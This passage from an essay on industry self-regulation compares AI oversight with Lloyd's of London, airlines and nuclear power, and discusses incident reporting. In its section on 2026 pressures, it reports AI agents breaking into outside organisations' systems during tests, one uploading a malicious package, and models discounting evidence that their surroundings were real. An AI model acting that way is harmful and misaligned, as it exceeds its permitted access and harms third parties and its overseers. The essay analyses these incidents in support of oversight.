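| Airlines | First of two crashes, May 1996 | Joint safety team, autumn 1997 | About a year and a half | Yes |
| Chemicals | Bhopal, December 1984 | Responsible Care in the US, October 1989 | Almost 5 years | Yes, but it did not enforce the codes |
| Lloyd's | First overall loss, June 1991 | FSA supervision, November 2001 | 10 years 5 months | For solvency only |

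Lloyd's was typical in that a disaster came first. Change took much longer there than in the other cases, partly because Parliament needs more time to create a regulator than an industry needs to start its own programme. The nuclear industry and the airlines already had regulators that could shut them down.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found that industries are more likely to govern themselves when the risks are obvious, the field is small and the government looks ready to step in. Governments usually turn the rules into law afterwards. AI fits the conditions for self-governance well, but whether governments will turn the industry's rules into law depends on pressures that were still building in late 2026.

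### The pressures on AI in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computer systems of several outside organisations. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported.

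In the four break-ins by Anthropic's models, the company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

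The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, responded within months. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. This lets it examine whether a lab misled its customers about safety, which is a different job from deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

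On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. The Names were in a stronger position because they had already lost money and could point to mistakes by particular underwriters. They could also refuse to pay what Lloyd's said they owed, which threatened its ability to trade. The nonprofits have no payments to withhold from the labs, so the lawsuit is their only leverage.

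Foreign governments are more like New York's insurance department. The labs want to sell in Australia and Europe, and a government there could require them to follow safety rules to enter its market, without waiting for Washington. But such a government would probably protect its own citizens first, as happened at Lloyd's.

Several of the pressures that brought outside oversight to Lloyd's are missing in AI. No AI incident has caused a loss anywhere near £8 billion, and no large group of legislators faces ruin because of one. Investors are not holding back either, and they bought Anthropic's shares in record amounts after it had disclosed its break-ins. This should not be very surprising, since the companies that joined Lloyd's in 1994 did not wait for a regulator.

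AI is ahead of Lloyd's in one respect, because parts of the industry asked for public oversight early. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), written partly by staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, states that self-regulation is an important first step but unlikely to be enough. Lloyd's did not accept the equivalent point about its own market until 1995. But Meta and Nvidia opposed a federal regulator in 2026, and the Joint Commitment that followed created none. In 1998 Parliament could also add Lloyd's to a larger reform already under way, whereas Congress has no such reform to which it could easily add AI.

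Labs can also restrain themselves. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The decision was costly, and few underwriters in the LMX spiral showed similar restraint. But OpenAI chose the tests and the standard, and a lab in more financial trouble might have chosen differently. Such a decision can weaken the case for a regulator by suggesting that the industry does not need one.

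### If the damage cannot be undone

The most serious objection to learning from Lloyd's is that its losses were mostly financial. Equitas could collect money from people who had it, cap what the worst-hit Names owed and keep paying claims. No such settlement could repair the harm from an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over a powerful AI system, so a government that waits for a disaster before acting may act too late.

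Delay also does more harm when a disaster is irreversible. At Lloyd's, a longer delay could increase the losses, but somebody could still pay them. Suppose, for illustration, that unregulated AI development carries a 0.5% chance of an irreversible disaster each year and that good regulation would remove it. A two-year delay would add about a 1% risk, and a delay as long as the one at Lloyd's after June 1991 would add about 5%.

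The history of aviation shows how many people can die while an industry learns from disasters. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, puts deaths in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began at about 185,000. Investigators could learn from each crash because it destroyed one or two aircraft and left the rest of the world intact. The worst AI accidents might leave no one able to investigate.

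One reply is that near-misses may prompt action before a catastrophe happens. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but the nuclear industry had set up INPO within nine months. The AI break-ins of 2026 did little direct damage, but the FTC was demanding documents within months. Labs also share an interest in preventing a serious accident because, as Trout points out, an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole industry, including labs that had done nothing wrong.

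I think this reply is about half right.

Near-misses brought quick action in the nuclear industry partly because the NRC already had the power to close plants. At Lloyd's, the Sasse affair was a near-miss too, and Parliament responded by giving the self-regulator more power and protecting it from lawsuits. That probably made outside regulation seem less urgent, and the government left Lloyd's to regulate itself even after the PCW fraud came to light.

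People also tend to fix only the particular thing that went wrong. After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, Congress and the oil industry made tankers safer and prepared better for tanker spills. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion found that they had done too little to apply the same lessons to deepwater drilling. AI labs could likewise stop their models from breaking out of cybersecurity tests and still miss a danger in biology.

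People can learn from a near-miss only if they hear about it. Everybody knew about Three Mile Island, but when a model misbehaves in a test, its lab may be the only one that knows. Aviation deals with a similar problem by making it safe to report mistakes. In 2017 an airline crew accidentally landed on a taxiway and voluntarily reported it. The FAA learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the airport could fix the hazard before another crew made the same mistake.

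The Open Secure AI Alliance has drafted a plan for sharing reports of AI incidents. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot welcomes the comparison with aviation but notes that pilots, unlike AI labs, can send their reports to NASA, a public body that neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. AI labs would need a similar recipient that they trusted enough to tell about embarrassing failures. Governments would also need a rule for the most serious cases, so that a country would not have to wait three months to learn that an AI agent had breached its health data.
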